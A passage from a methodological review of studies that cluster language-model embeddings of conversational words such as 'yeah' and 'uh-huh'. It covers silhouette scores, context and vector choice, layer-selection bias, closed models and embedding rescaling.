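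This comparison has several weaknesses. The probes for BERT and GPT-2 had five passes through the training data and those for LLaMA-3 and Qwen-3 had three, so some of the gap between the models may come from how the probes were trained. BERT's half-point drop could easily be noise. The probes also cover every kind of utterance, and a model might represent questions and instructions well but backchannels badly. Still, this comparison is the only measurement in the study that uses human labels for what people were doing with their words, and it does not support the idea that a higher silhouette score means a better grasp of function.

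The two versions of GPT-2 allow a cleaner comparison, since they differ mainly in their training task. After PCA, the version trained to predict the next token had higher averages in all four comparisons than the version trained to predict changes of speaker. One might expect the opposite if the clusters reflected conversational function, since an "um" often means that the speaker wants to go on, and an "uh-huh" that the listener is happy to let them. Wang and colleagues call the difference slight, which is fair for Japanese. But in English with one context, their summary with margins of error gives 0.311 ± 0.020 for next-token training and 0.211 ± 0.018 for the other task.

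### "Uh-huh" improved and "uh" mostly did not

The averages also hide large differences between expressions. For three expressions, the following table shows how often fine-tuning raised the English score after PCA, out of the 12 available combinations of model, training task and context.

| Expression | Rose | Fell | LLaMA-3, one context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "uh-huh" | 12 | 0 | 0.191 → 0.431 |
| "um" | 8 | 4 | 0.127 → 0.149 |
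| "uh" | 3 | 9 | 0.114 → 0.097 |

Fine-tuning usually made the clusters slightly less distinct for "uh", the most common expression in the English data. Weighting the average by frequency would have given "uh" about a quarter of the total weight and made the improvement look smaller in most of the comparisons.

The contrast may reflect where the expressions occur. As Wang and colleagues observe, fillers usually have other words around them, while backchannels tend to stand alone as whole utterances. An "uh" can appear in the middle of almost any sentence, so its vectors probably vary with the topic in many directions at once. "Uh-huh" appears in fewer kinds of context, and a model could separate the uses that stand alone from the rest without representing anything about attention or agreement. Alternatively, people may use "uh" for fewer purposes, in which case an accurate model would show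 no distinct groups. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

### What the number of clusters adds

Wang and colleagues also used the number of clusters, k, as evidence. They reasoned that a model with little knowledge of an expression gives it more or less random vectors, for which the best k could be very small or very large. They therefore expected fine-tuning to raise a small k and reduce a large one, and they report that it did.

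The starting assumption is doubtful. A model computes its vectors from the input by fixed steps, and words like "yeah" and "well" are not rare in written text. The researchers observed that the expressions had high ID numbers in the models' vocabularies, and took this to mean that the expressions appeared late in training or not at all. But they also mention in their appendix that they added the expressions to the vocabularies, and new entries normally receive the highest numbers. If the models without fine-tuning used these new entries, the "before" scores would partly describe untrained tokens and understate what the original models had learned about "yeah" from ordinary text.

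The prediction is also too easy to satisfy. The researchers set no boundary between a small k and a large one, so they can count a change in either direction as an improvement. In the English no-context results after PCA, the best k for "yeah" in LLaMA-3 went from 2 to 3 and the best k for "okay" in GPT-2 went from 15 to 3, and both changes fit the prediction. But the researchers only tried values from 2 to 15. If a k that starts at either limit changes, it can only move toward the middle of that range, so random changes would tend to produce the same pattern.

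The best k varied little in most cases. It was 2 in 989 of the 1,320 published entries (75%), and 2 or 3 in 92%. For LLaMA-3 in English with one context, it was 2 for all 15 expressions before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, with PCA applied, it was still 2 for 13 of them, but 4 for "oh yeah" and 3 for "mmhmm".

Freeman and colleagues needed six common categories for "yeah", so two clusters are few for a word like that. One of the two might still contain mostly backchannels, which would be informative. But the silhouette score often favours two broad groups even when the data contain finer ones, so a best k of 2 doesn't show that the model distinguishes exactly two functions or that it fails to distinguish six.

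### Separate words and separate functions

In the study's t-SNE plots, each of the 15 expressions has its own colour. LLaMA-3's colours overlap heavily before fine-tuning and form patches with fairly clear borders afterwards. This shows that the model's vectors for different expressions, such as "uh" and "yeah", have moved apart. The silhouette scores measure whether the occurrences of a single expression, such as "yeah", fall into groups, which they could fail to do even if the model separated all 15 expressions perfectly.

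BERT comes close to illustrating this. Its plots have clear borders between the expressions even before fine-tuning, yet in English it has the lowest silhouette scores of the four models. Wang and colleagues also note that more context often sharpens the borders in the English plots, although it usually lowers the silhouette scores. Their charts of the distances between average vectors, like the plots, compare different expressions with one another. Fine-tuning makes those distances more pronounced in LLaMA-3 and Qwen-3.

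Only the silhouette scores and the number of clusters, k, therefore bear on the functions of a single expression, and neither shows what the members of a group have in common. Wang and colleagues did not compare any cluster with human labels of function, although suitable labels existed for part of their material. Figueroa, Adigwe and colleagues (2022), in *Annotation of Communicative Functions of Short Feedback Tokens in Switchboard*, had labelled 1,627 short responses from the same telephone calls and found that words such as "yeah" were ambiguous. Wang and colleagues cite that work as a reason to expect several groups per expression.

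They could have looked up the cluster of each labelled "yeah" and counted how often agreements and backchannels fell into different clusters. With 1,627 labels spread over many expressions, the test would have been weak for rare ones such as "mmhmm" but probably adequate for "yeah". Qian and Skantze, whose embeddings came from contrastive training, did examine function and report that the embeddings carry information about it.

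## Choosing the context and the vector

Before clustering, the researcher must decide how much of the conversation to give the model and which vector will represent the expression. These choices can matter more than fine-tuning. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the amount of context affected LLaMA-3's English scores more than fine-tuning did.

### How surrounding text enters a vector

The attention formula given earlier left out the learned matrices. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the full version that Llama models use. In each layer, the model rescales a token's vector and multiplies it by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The score between tokens i and j is

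s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

where d is the length of the query. The model then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

Attention adds up the values v_j in these proportions, multiplies the total by another matrix, and adds the result to token i's existing vector. A second step, the feed-forward block, then processes each token separately, so one token's vector can affect another's only through attention.

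Suppose "yeah" follows the words "close it", and its attention scores are 2 with "close", 0 with "it" and 1 with itself. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so "close" contributes most to what attention adds to "yeah". If the speaker continues with "but", which also scores 2, a bidirectional model gives "close" and "but" a weight of 0.40 each. A causal model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly 0. Every layer applies the same rule, so later text can't affect "yeah" indirectly either.

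### "One utterance either side" in GPT-2 and BERT

The two kinds of model therefore get different information from the same input. The table shows which other words can affect the vector for "yeah" in "yeah but you haven't got a kid".

| Input | GPT-2 (causal) | BERT (bidirectional) |
|---|---|---|
| The utterance alone | None | The rest of the utterance |
| One utterance either side | The utterance before | The utterance before, the rest of this one, and the one after |
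| This utterance and all earlier talk | All earlier talk | All earlier talk and the rest of this utterance |

The first row matters because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, the first token in a causal model can attend only to itself. If the researcher feeds in each utterance separately, every "yeah" that opens an utterance has the same vector, whatever comes next, so no clustering method can separate "yeah, absolutely" from "yeah but you haven't got a kid".

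A speaker marker at the start of the input would produce two such vectors, one per speaker. K-means with k = 2 could then separate the speakers perfectly and get an excellent score. Wang and colleagues used speaker markers in fine-tuning, so anyone repeating their study should check whether the markers are also in the input used to extract the vectors.

To compare BERT fairly with a causal model, a researcher can cut off BERT's input right after the expression, so that neither model's input includes later text. Restoring that text in a second BERT run then shows what it contributes. With a causal model, the only way to include the other speaker's reaction is to use the vector of a later token, such as the last one in the next utterance. But that vector also reflects whatever else the next utterance is about.

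### Which vector stands for the expression

| Vector | What it includes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The expression's own token | The word and the context that attention has added | Contains no later text in a causal model |
| Average over the expression's tokens | Every piece of an expression such as "uh-huh" | Hides differences between the pieces |
| Sentence vector | The whole utterance | Topic or sentence type can outweigh the expression |
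| Last token of the utterance | Everything up to that point, even in a causal model | Often belongs to another word or a full stop |
| Difference between versions with and without the expression | The change that the expression makes | Has no clear meaning if the expression is the whole utterance |

In a study of one expression, the vector for the expression's own token is a natural place to start. If the model splits the expression into pieces, averaging their vectors is reasonable, though in a causal model the vector for the first piece of "uh-huh" is computed without the second. Only the last piece's vector can reflect the whole expression, so a useful check is whether using it alone gives the same clusters.

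A sentence vector can be the average of all the token vectors or the vector of a special token that the model adds to the input. Sorahi, Tang and Kazemian (2026), in *The Impact of Synthetic Data Augmentation on Discourse-Pragmatic Function Classification*, used an average. They trained a classifier to distinguish four functions of "look", including calling for attention ("look, this is important") and reacting with surprise ("oh, look!"). They had 410 labelled examples and used RoBERTa, a bidirectional model related to BERT. When trained only on real examples, the classifier was right 66.8% of the time, compared with about 70% for always choosing the most common function.

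One possible reason is that the average gives "look" no more weight than any other token. But two of the four functions had only 34 and 18 examples, and adding artificial examples raised accuracy to as much as 74.8%, so scarce data was at least part of the problem. A comparison with the vector of "look" itself would help separate the two causes.

The form of averaging may matter less. In *Causal Emotion Recognition in Conversation*, Jeong and Nyamathi (2026) compared plain averages with averages weighted towards the start or end of an utterance and found no reliable difference in how well a classifier recognised emotions. But emotion is usually a property of the whole utterance, so this result may not hold for the function of a single word.

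The difference method runs the model on the utterance with and without the expression, and subtracts one sentence vector from the other. A study of Singlish particles, discussed later, clusters such differences. Subtraction removes much of what the two versions share, such as the topic. But deleting a word also shifts the position of every word after it, and the difference includes any effect of that shift. Deleting an unimportant word from the same place instead would give a rough idea of the size of that effect.

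### Did punctuation decide the groups?

An experiment by Storer and Zimmerman (October 2026) shows how much the choice of vector can change the groups. In *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, they fed sentences to RoBERTa one word at a time and recomputed the vectors after each addition. Because RoBERTa is bidirectional, adding a word changes the vectors of the earlier words.

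In one part of the study, every sentence contained "run" and was a statement, a question, a command or an exclamation. Storer and Zimmerman followed the vector of the special token at the start of the input as they added to each sentence. By the end of the sentence, these vectors had largely separated by sentence type. For statements and commands, the last addition produced an extreme jump towards the final group. That addition included the closing punctuation mark, which they suspected was the cause.

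Their other results suggest that punctuation was only part of the cause. Clustering put all the commands in one group and all the questions in another, but spread the exclamations over these two groups and a third. If the marks alone had determined the groups, the exclamations should have stayed together. The researchers also replaced question marks and exclamation marks with full stops and trained classifiers to recognise the sentence type from the vectors' movements. The classifiers had relied heavily on punctuation, but they still reached at least 80% accuracy without those marks. Word order probably helped, since it is often distinctive in English questions. A more direct test would repeat the clustering on sentences without any closing marks.

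The vectors of "run" itself were organised less by sentence type and more by the word's meaning, such as running a program or running for office. So the same sentences in the same model can appear to be organised by sentence type or by word meaning, depending on which token the researcher picks.

In transcripts of speech, punctuation reflects the transcriber's judgement. A transcriber who hears hesitation might write "yeah..." and one who hears agreement might write "yeah.", so the marks can reveal part of the answer. Żelasko, Pappagari and Dehak (2021), in *What Helps Transformers Recognize Conversational Structure?*, found that punctuation had a "massive effect" on how well models divided conversations into dialogue acts and labelled them. A mark after "yeah" can change the word's vector in BERT but not in GPT-2. If the researcher uses the last token's vector, it may belong to the punctuation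 mark instead of the word. It makes sense to run the analysis with and without punctuation and report both results.

### Two explanations for falling scores

The suggestion by Wang and colleagues that context dilutes the vectors is plausible, and a simple calculation shows how the scores could fall without any loss of information about function. Suppose the centres of two groups are a squared distance of 6 apart, and two members of the same group are typically a squared distance of 2 apart. If the variation within the groups is random, members of different groups are about 6 + 2 = 8 apart, and a typical silhouette score is roughly

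1 − √(2/8) = 0.5

If varied topics raise the squared distance within groups to 8 but leave the groups' centres as far apart as before, the squared distance between groups rises to 14 and the score falls to 1 − √(8/14), or about 0.24.

The rival explanation is that repeated vectors inflated the scores computed without context. Identical vectors in a cluster of their own each score 1, the maximum. If half of all uses of "yeah" open an utterance and therefore share one vector, and the other half score 0 on average, the overall score is 0.5. Adding the previous utterance makes the vectors differ, which removes this inflation.

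In causal models, this effect must occur wherever many uses of an expression come at the start of the input, though its size is unknown. It should be weaker in BERT, where two uses have the same vector only if the whole input is the same. Before fine-tuning and without context, BERT did have the lowest average in English. But in Japanese it scored higher than GPT-2 and Qwen-3, so repetition can't explain all the differences between models.

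The first position may distort the scores in another way, because many causal models give the first token a few extremely large values. Sun and colleagues tested every token in the vocabularies of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. In both models, over 99% of the tokens produced such values when placed first in the input, but they rarely did so in later positions. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that the length of first-token vectors in GPT-2 Medium grew from about 500 to 3,600 in the third layer. K-means could therefore produce two very distinct groups, expressions that come first in the input and all the rest.

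This may have affected the backchannel study, but there are reasons to doubt it. Sun and colleagues found that the models cancel the extreme values in the layers near the end, and the study's main scores come from the last layer. The first position may also have held the special marker that Wang and colleagues put before each expression, or the start token that some models add automatically.

The risk is greater in the middle layers. In Qwen 3 8B, the extreme values appear in layer 7 of 36 and disappear in the last two layers. Wang and colleagues' extra tests on this model used layers 9, 18 and 27, all within this range. Full stops and line breaks can produce the same extreme values, which is another reason to be careful with last-token vectors.

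Position can shape clusters even without extreme values. In *From BERT's Point of View*, Schuster and Hegelich (2022) replaced chosen words with a mask token, so the vectors started out the same and could differ only through context and position. They clustered the resulting vectors and trained classifiers to predict each vector's cluster. In many settings, a classifier given only the word's position did at least half as well as one given the parts of speech of the surrounding words in order. In two sets of tweets, clustering the vectors from BERT's last layer set apart words at the end of a sentence.

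A researcher could decide between the explanations by extracting the vectors under four conditions:

1. The utterance alone.
2. The utterance after a fixed neutral passage, the same for every example.
3. The utterance after an unrelated passage from another conversation, different for each example.
4. The utterance after the words that really preceded it.

The passages in conditions 2 to 4 should have the same number of tokens, because length alone can change a vector. When Storer and Zimmerman added random tokens around the word "bank", its vector in RoBERTa kept changing as the input grew. The expression should also appear in the same position in its utterance in every example, such as at the start.

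In a causal model, a drop in the score from condition 1 to condition 2 would suggest that being in the first position had raised it, because the neutral passage moves the expression out of that position but leaves the repeated vectors identical. A drop from condition 2 to condition 3 would reflect both the loss of repetition and the addition of varied content. To separate these two effects, the researcher could rescore condition 1 with only one copy of each identical vector. If little of the high score remains, repetition had produced most of it. Comparing conditions 3 and 4 would show whether the real conversation has any effect that unrelated text lacks.

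Holding the place in the utterance fixed can discard useful information. Jeong and Nyamathi examined 5,286 discourse markers in acted conversations and found that 21.9% of those in sad utterances came near the start, compared with 28–32% for other emotions. A cluster that follows position in the utterance may therefore be partly related to what speakers are doing. The four conditions can only show whether position in the model's input produces the cluster.

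### How much context helps on labelled tasks

Studies with human labels mostly find that more conversation helps models recognise what people are doing, which makes the lower silhouette scores surprising. Żelasko and colleagues trained two models on the Switchboard telephone calls, which Wang and colleagues also used, and on recorded meetings. One version of each model received a single turn, and another received the surrounding conversation. The wider context helped the models distinguish many kinds of dialogue act, especially the rare ones. It included later turns as well as earlier ones, so the result doesn't show how much the earlier turns alone contribute.

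Two other studies tested earlier turns specifically. He and Xu (2025), in *Automated Classification of Tutors' Dialogue Acts Using Generative AI*, asked GPT-4 to label tutors' replies as questions, hints, corrections or confirmations. Adding one or two preceding turns improved its performance. Jeong and Nyamathi varied the number of preceding turns over a much wider range. With four emotions to choose from, their score (a weighted F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms) changed as follows:

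| Preceding turns | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9% |
| 10 | 79.4% |
| 30 | 80.6% |
| 50 | 80.7% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the first ten turns. A study of "yeah" may need fewer, because emotions may persist over many turns, whereas the function of a "yeah" probably depends mostly on the turn just before it.

Jeong and Nyamathi also encoded each turn separately and used a second network to combine the vectors, so context improved recognition without changing the utterance's own vector. A clustering study could similarly join the expression's vector to a separate vector for the previous turn, but the topic of that turn could then dominate the distances.

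These studies all trained or prompted a model to find particular categories, and none used silhouette scores. They show that the preceding conversation contains useful information, though clusters may not reflect it. They are still a good reason not to choose the amount of context by maximising the silhouette score. With a causal model, that could favour feeding in each utterance alone. Every "yeah" that opens an utterance would then have the same vector, so its function could not affect the clusters.

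## Choosing the model and the layer

For a given input and token, the vector depends on the model and the layer. BERT has 12 layers and LLaMA-3 8B has 32, so these two models produce 44 sets of vectors for the same instances of "yeah". A researcher who tries all 44 and reports only the best silhouette score will tend to overstate how distinct the groups are.

### Why the same transcript gives different clusters

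The training task affects which layers best capture sentence similarity, but models trained on the same task can also differ. In *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) measured how closely distances between sentence vectors matched people's ratings of the sentences' similarity. For each layer, they trained a projection to make the match as close as possible. The correlation reached 0.77 in RoBERTa and 0.71 in BERT, in both cases close to the last layer. ELECTRA has a similar design but learns to spot words that another network has replaced. Its correlation peaked at 0.74 around layers 8 to 10 of 24 and then fell. Llama and OPT are both causal models with the same architecture, yet their correlations varied across layers in markedly different ways. Models of different sizes within a family mostly showed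 similar patterns. A result from one family is therefore weak evidence about another, even where the design is the same.

An expression like "uh-huh" may be a single token in one model and several in another. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found that BERT tends to split words into more pieces than GPT-2 does. When they tested analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" on the models' starting vectors, whole-word vectors gave much better answers than averages over pieces. If a researcher averages over the pieces of "uh-huh" in one model and uses a single vector in another, the clusters could differ for that reason alone.

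The models were also trained on different text. Li and Subramani give rough totals of 8 billion tokens for GPT-2 and 13 billion for BERT, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. Wang and colleagues assume that transcribed speech makes up a small share of the training text, but they give no figures for the four models in their backchannel study. That study also compares languages. LLaMA-3 and Qwen-3 are multilingual, but the English and Japanese versions of GPT-2 are separate models, one with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, the other with 24 layers and 1,024. A gap between GPT-2's English and Japanese scores could therefore come from the language or from the model.

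Wider vectors can lower a silhouette score, because extra dimensions that vary for unrelated reasons spread out the members of each group, just as varied topics did in the earlier calculation. But width alone is a poor guide to the score, because some models concentrate their variation in very few directions. Li and Subramani found that one or two directions could account for 50–90% of the variation in the middle layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, while in Llama it took hundreds. A few dimensions with extreme values seem to cause this concentration, and they also cause problems for rescaling and projection.

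Finally, fine-tuning can change some models more than others. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3 and Qwen-3 with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. They used these additions in only two of the attention matrices. They mention no such restrictions for BERT or GPT-2.

### Which comparisons are legitimate

Because of these differences, it is not safe to compare raw silhouette scores between models. LLaMA-3 and BERT, for example, differ in almost everything just listed, and only LLaMA-3 is subject to the effect of repeated vectors in causal models. Wang and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they call LLaMA-3's clusters the best of the four.

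A change within one model is easier to interpret if the token, layer, projection and rule for choosing k stay the same. To test whether fine-tuning on conversation taught the model anything about function, the researcher also needs a matched control. One option is to fine-tune a second copy for just as long on the same transcripts, with the backchannels moved to random places. If the clusters tighten as much in that copy, the gain can't be due to learning where people use backchannels. A copy fine-tuned on written text would show how much of the gain comes from further training of any kind.

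An untrained copy of the model is another useful control, which Elman's study lacked. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) applied it to six models of brain recordings. With a simple probe on sleep and emotion tasks, the untrained copies did at least as well as the trained ones for half of the models. Even random weights preserve much of the information in the input. In a language model, that would include position and neighbouring words, which may be enough to produce clusters.

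A researcher can reasonably count how many models' scores move in the same direction, and it is informative that all four rose after fine-tuning and PCA. Comparing the sizes of the rises is riskier, because the training methods differed and a gain of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in two different embedding spaces. Ranking the models requires an outside standard, such as agreement with the same human labels on the same examples.

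### What changes with depth

Li and Subramani summarise early studies of BERT, which suggested that the lower layers capture spelling and word form, the middle layers syntax, and the top layers meaning and context. Later work found a less tidy pattern. Li and Subramani studied 25 models, from BERT to models with about 8 billion parameters. At each layer, they trained probes to identify a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense. The table gives the accuracy for base forms in English, with layer depth as a percentage of the model's total depth.

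| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 85.8% | 77.3% | 66.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| DeBERTa V3 Large | 91.4% | 80.5% | 67.3% | 48.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-2 Small | 84.0% | 73.7% | 67.1% | 61.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.4% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 76.9% | 80.8% | 78.1% |

Word identity faded with depth, but far less in the two large recent models than in BERT or GPT-2. Probes identified inflection with 91–98% accuracy at every depth in all five models. The contrast may arise partly because there are many more base forms than inflections, which makes base forms harder to predict. The probes could also memorise individual words. In BERT Base, the probe for base forms beat one trained on random labels by only 9 to 13 points, compared with 35 to 61 points for inflection.

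In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) separated what a model stores about a word from what appears only when the prompt requires it. They tried to read facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, from 16 models. In a neutral sentence, the word's own tokens already carried this information, and about 70% of it was present in the starting vectors. When the prompt required the last letter, a further signal appeared at the end of the prompt, and it grew with model size only in the later layers. The number of letters in a word was barely readable at the word itself but clearly readable where the answer was due.

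Conversational function might behave like word length. A model may compute the function of a "yeah" only when it has to produce the next turn. If so, the information would appear in a late layer and at a later token. This is only a possibility, since spelling is very different from pragmatics, but it is a reason not to treat a failure to find the information at the "yeah" token as conclusive.

For properties of whole texts, the middle layers often do best. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested the vectors from every layer on 32 tasks that included classification and clustering. The best layer was often near the middle and beat the last one by 2% to 16% on average. They suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the training task, and that middle layers discard noise while keeping what matters. One of their measures describes how widely the tokens of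 a text spread out:

S = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along direction i. S is 0 if all of that length lies along one direction, and log 8 (about 2.08) if it is spread evenly over eight. S stayed high throughout BERT, but in Pythia, a causal model, it dropped sharply in the middle layers. S compares different tokens within a text, so it doesn't predict how well a thousand uses of "yeah" will cluster.

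More recent results suggest that the middle layers have a smaller advantage. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained probes on nine models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families, using 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. Using the ordinary output of the layer at 60% depth instead of the last layer's raised accuracy by at most 1.3 points, and lowered it by 1.1 in the smallest Llama. Using the rescaled vector that enters the feed-forward block at the same depth raised accuracy more, by 2.0 to 3.5 points. For that vector, the best depth was around 70% in Qwen3 and 50% in Llama3 and Gemma3. So a layer number such as "layer 20" doesn't identify the vector unless the researcher also states where in the layer it comes from.

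Part of the gap between the two studies may come from their methods. Unlike a trained probe, k-means can't ignore irrelevant directions, so the choice of layer may matter more for clustering than these probe results suggest.

In Nikolaev and Padó's tests, by contrast, causal models usually matched people's similarity ratings best in the last layer, though Llama did about as well in the middle. They used the last token's vector for these models, while Odonnat and colleagues averaged over tokens. The best layer also depended on the projection. When Nikolaev and Padó reduced GPT-2 Large's vectors to 16 dimensions, the last layer was best, with a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.28 for layer 24 of 36. With 64 dimensions, the last layer's correlation fell to 0.33, and layer 3 was the best of those they list, at 0.42. A layer may therefore be best only for a particular combination of task,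 token and projection.

None of these studies looked at the uses of a single conversational word. When every vector represents the same word, the word's identity, which early layers represent most clearly, can't separate them. The vectors in those layers then differ mainly in position and immediate neighbours. These differences could still form tight clusters, which might explain why Wang and colleagues found higher scores in shallow layers before fine-tuning. In a causal model, the last layer feeds directly into the prediction of the next token, so its clusters may separate a "yeah" that probably precedes "but" from one that probably ends the turn. That difference is related to function, though two speakers can end a turn with "yeah" for quite different reasons.

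### How picking the best layer inflates a result

If all 12 layers of a model are equally good, and their measured scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score will on average be about 0.033 above the true value. With 32 layers, the excess is about 0.041. Real errors are not independent, because neighbouring layers have similar vectors and the researcher scores them on the same examples, so the excess is usually smaller.

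Jeon and colleagues measured it directly. They chose a layer ŝ by its score on one set of recordings, the validation set, and compared its score M on a separate test set with that of the layer that happened to do best there:

π = max_s M_test(s) − M_test(ŝ)

This excess, π, averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191 in one case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, choosing the layer properly also reversed the conclusion about whether an earlier layer beat the last one. The uncorrected comparison is biased because the maximum over all layers can never be lower than the last layer's score.

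In language models the excess has been smaller. Acharya and colleagues found 0.001 to 0.019 per task, and *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports at most 0.010 for probes that detect a model's false statements. The brain recordings sometimes came from very few people, which may explain the difference. Freeman and colleagues found only 57 reluctant uses of "yeah", and a study with that few might be closer to the brain recordings than to the large language datasets.

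The simplest remedy is to fix the layer before looking at any scores. The last layer and 60% depth are both obvious choices. Odonnat and colleagues recovered 86% of the possible gain with their fixed rule, but they derived the rule from the same tests they used to evaluate it, so that figure is somewhat optimistic. A new study of conversation that adopts 60% in advance avoids this problem.

The researcher can choose the layer on half of the conversations, report the score on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results. Each conversation should go entirely into one half, because a speaker or topic that appears in both would make them too similar. The researcher should also choose k, the projection and the amount of context on the same half as the layer. Trying 32 layers with 14 values of k alone gives 448 chances to find a high score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant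 Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of this method for probes. It compares all 32 layers by repeatedly dividing the training data and takes the earliest layer with the highest score, so the test data plays no part in the choice.

When the layer is chosen by silhouette score, splitting the data solves only part of the problem. It removes the benefit of chance errors, but a layer that separates uses of "yeah" by position will do so in both halves, so choosing the highest score reliably selects the layer where position is clearest. If human labels are available, it is better to choose the layer whose clusters agree most with the labels in the first half. Otherwise, it is safer to fix the layer in advance.

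Either way, the report should show the score at every layer, for both the model and an untrained copy. In one of the brain-recording models, Jeon and colleagues found an early peak that also appeared in the untrained copy, so training could not have caused it. Showing every layer also reveals whether the chosen one stands out. *BLADE* (2026) reports ten runs of a procedure that picks the few layers most useful for judging whether a model has reasoned long enough. The runs chose largely different layers but performed almost equally well. If layer 19 scores only slightly higher than the others, that is therefore poor evidence that a model handles backchannels there.

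### Closed models

The methods described so far require access to a model's internal vectors. The companies that run closed models can read these vectors, but outside researchers generally receive only the output. Wang and colleagues left out GPT-4 and Gemini, citing limited computing power, but more computing power would not have given them access to the vectors.

Outsiders can test a closed model's behaviour instead. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) compares the closed GPT-4o with the open Qwen2.5-7B on phenomena such as irony and indirect speech. GPT-4o did worse than people on irony with ordinary prompts, but matched them when the prompt drew on a theory of pragmatics, so a poor result can reflect the prompt as well as the model. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025), models had to infer why a speaker chose one wording over another, and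 further training after the initial stage improved their answers. Outsiders can seldom make that comparison on closed models, because it requires versions from different stages of training, which companies seldom release.

To test a closed model on "yeah", a researcher could give it two conversations that differ only in the turn before the word. That turn is an explanation in the first and a proposal in the second, and the model writes what comes next. If it continues the explanation in the first and treats the proposal as accepted in the second, it is responding to the difference. This tests competence more directly than clustering does, but it can't show how the model represents the difference internally.

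Researchers can cluster an open model's embeddings in place of a closed model's, but the results are weak evidence about the closed model. Layer profiles differ between model families, and the late-layer signal that Acharya and colleagues found grew with size among models of up to 14 billion parameters, so a much larger closed model may differ in the very layers of interest.

Commercial embedding services return a vector for any text a customer sends, but the vector typically comes from a separate model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so these services don't usually solve the problem. Google's EmbeddingGemma, for example, is derived from Gemma3 but is a separate model. Such training changes the geometry. Skean and colleagues compared Llama-3 with two embedding models built from it, which also let later text affect earlier tokens. Measured by S, the tokens of a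 text were more spread out than in Llama-3 in one of these models and less spread out in the other.

These services also usually return a single vector for the whole text, so the researcher can't pick out the token for "yeah" or choose a layer. Clusters of these vectors may help sort transcripts, but they are evidence about the embedding model, not the chatbot the same company sells.

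## Rescaling and projecting the vectors

K-means and the silhouette score both depend on distances between vectors, and in many models a few dimensions determine most of each distance. A group in BERT's raw vectors may therefore reflect only two or three of their 768 dimensions. Researchers can rescale or project the vectors to prevent this, but each method can also remove the groups they are looking for.

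### How one dimension can outweigh the rest

Suppose 767 of BERT's 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1 across the occurrences of "yeah", and the last has a standard deviation of 50. The total variance is 767 × 1² + 50² = 3,267, and the last dimension accounts for 2,500 of it, or about 77%. It accounts for the same share of the average squared distance between two vectors, because that average is twice the total variance. K-means with k = 2 would mostly separate occurrences with high values in this dimension from those with low values.

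Real models can come fairly close to this. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) examined sentence vectors from 19 models and found that a single dimension held 41% of the variance in GPT-2. Models differ greatly, however. Li and Subramani found individual values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were only 30 to 40.

A related problem is anisotropy, which means that the vectors crowd into a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions. Researchers often measure it with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and leaves out their lengths:

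cos(u, v) = Σ u_i v_i / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and averages about 0 for vectors with random directions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found an average of 0.885 for random pairs of words from Wikipedia in GPT-2's last layer. Because the cosine is a sum over dimensions, they could also calculate each dimension's contribution. Three dimensions contributed 97% of GPT-2's average. In BERT's eleventh layer, one dimension contributed 88%. Without it, the cosines explained only about 5% of the variation in the original ones, and the most similar pairs were mostly different ones.

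Anisotropy does not always distort k-means, however, because k-means depends on how much each dimension varies, not on its average value. One dimension in XLNet's last layer averages 180, while the others average about 0. If it were exactly 180 in every vector, it would push all the cosines towards 1 but add nothing to the Euclidean distances that k-means uses. Anisotropy can also arise without extreme dimensions, as *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) points out, so a researcher should check the variances directly.

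### What each correction can destroy

The table applies five common corrections to the example with one dominant dimension.

| Step | The dominant dimension afterwards | What the step can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average vector | Still 77% of squared distances | Nothing that k-means uses |
| Standardise: also divide each dimension by its standard deviation | About 0.13% of squared distances | Groups that differ mainly in one dimension |
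| Remove the top principal components | Almost nothing | Anything else that varies in those directions |
| Use cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) | Can still dominate | Differences in length |
| Replace each value with its rank within the vector | One rank among 768 | The size of the differences |

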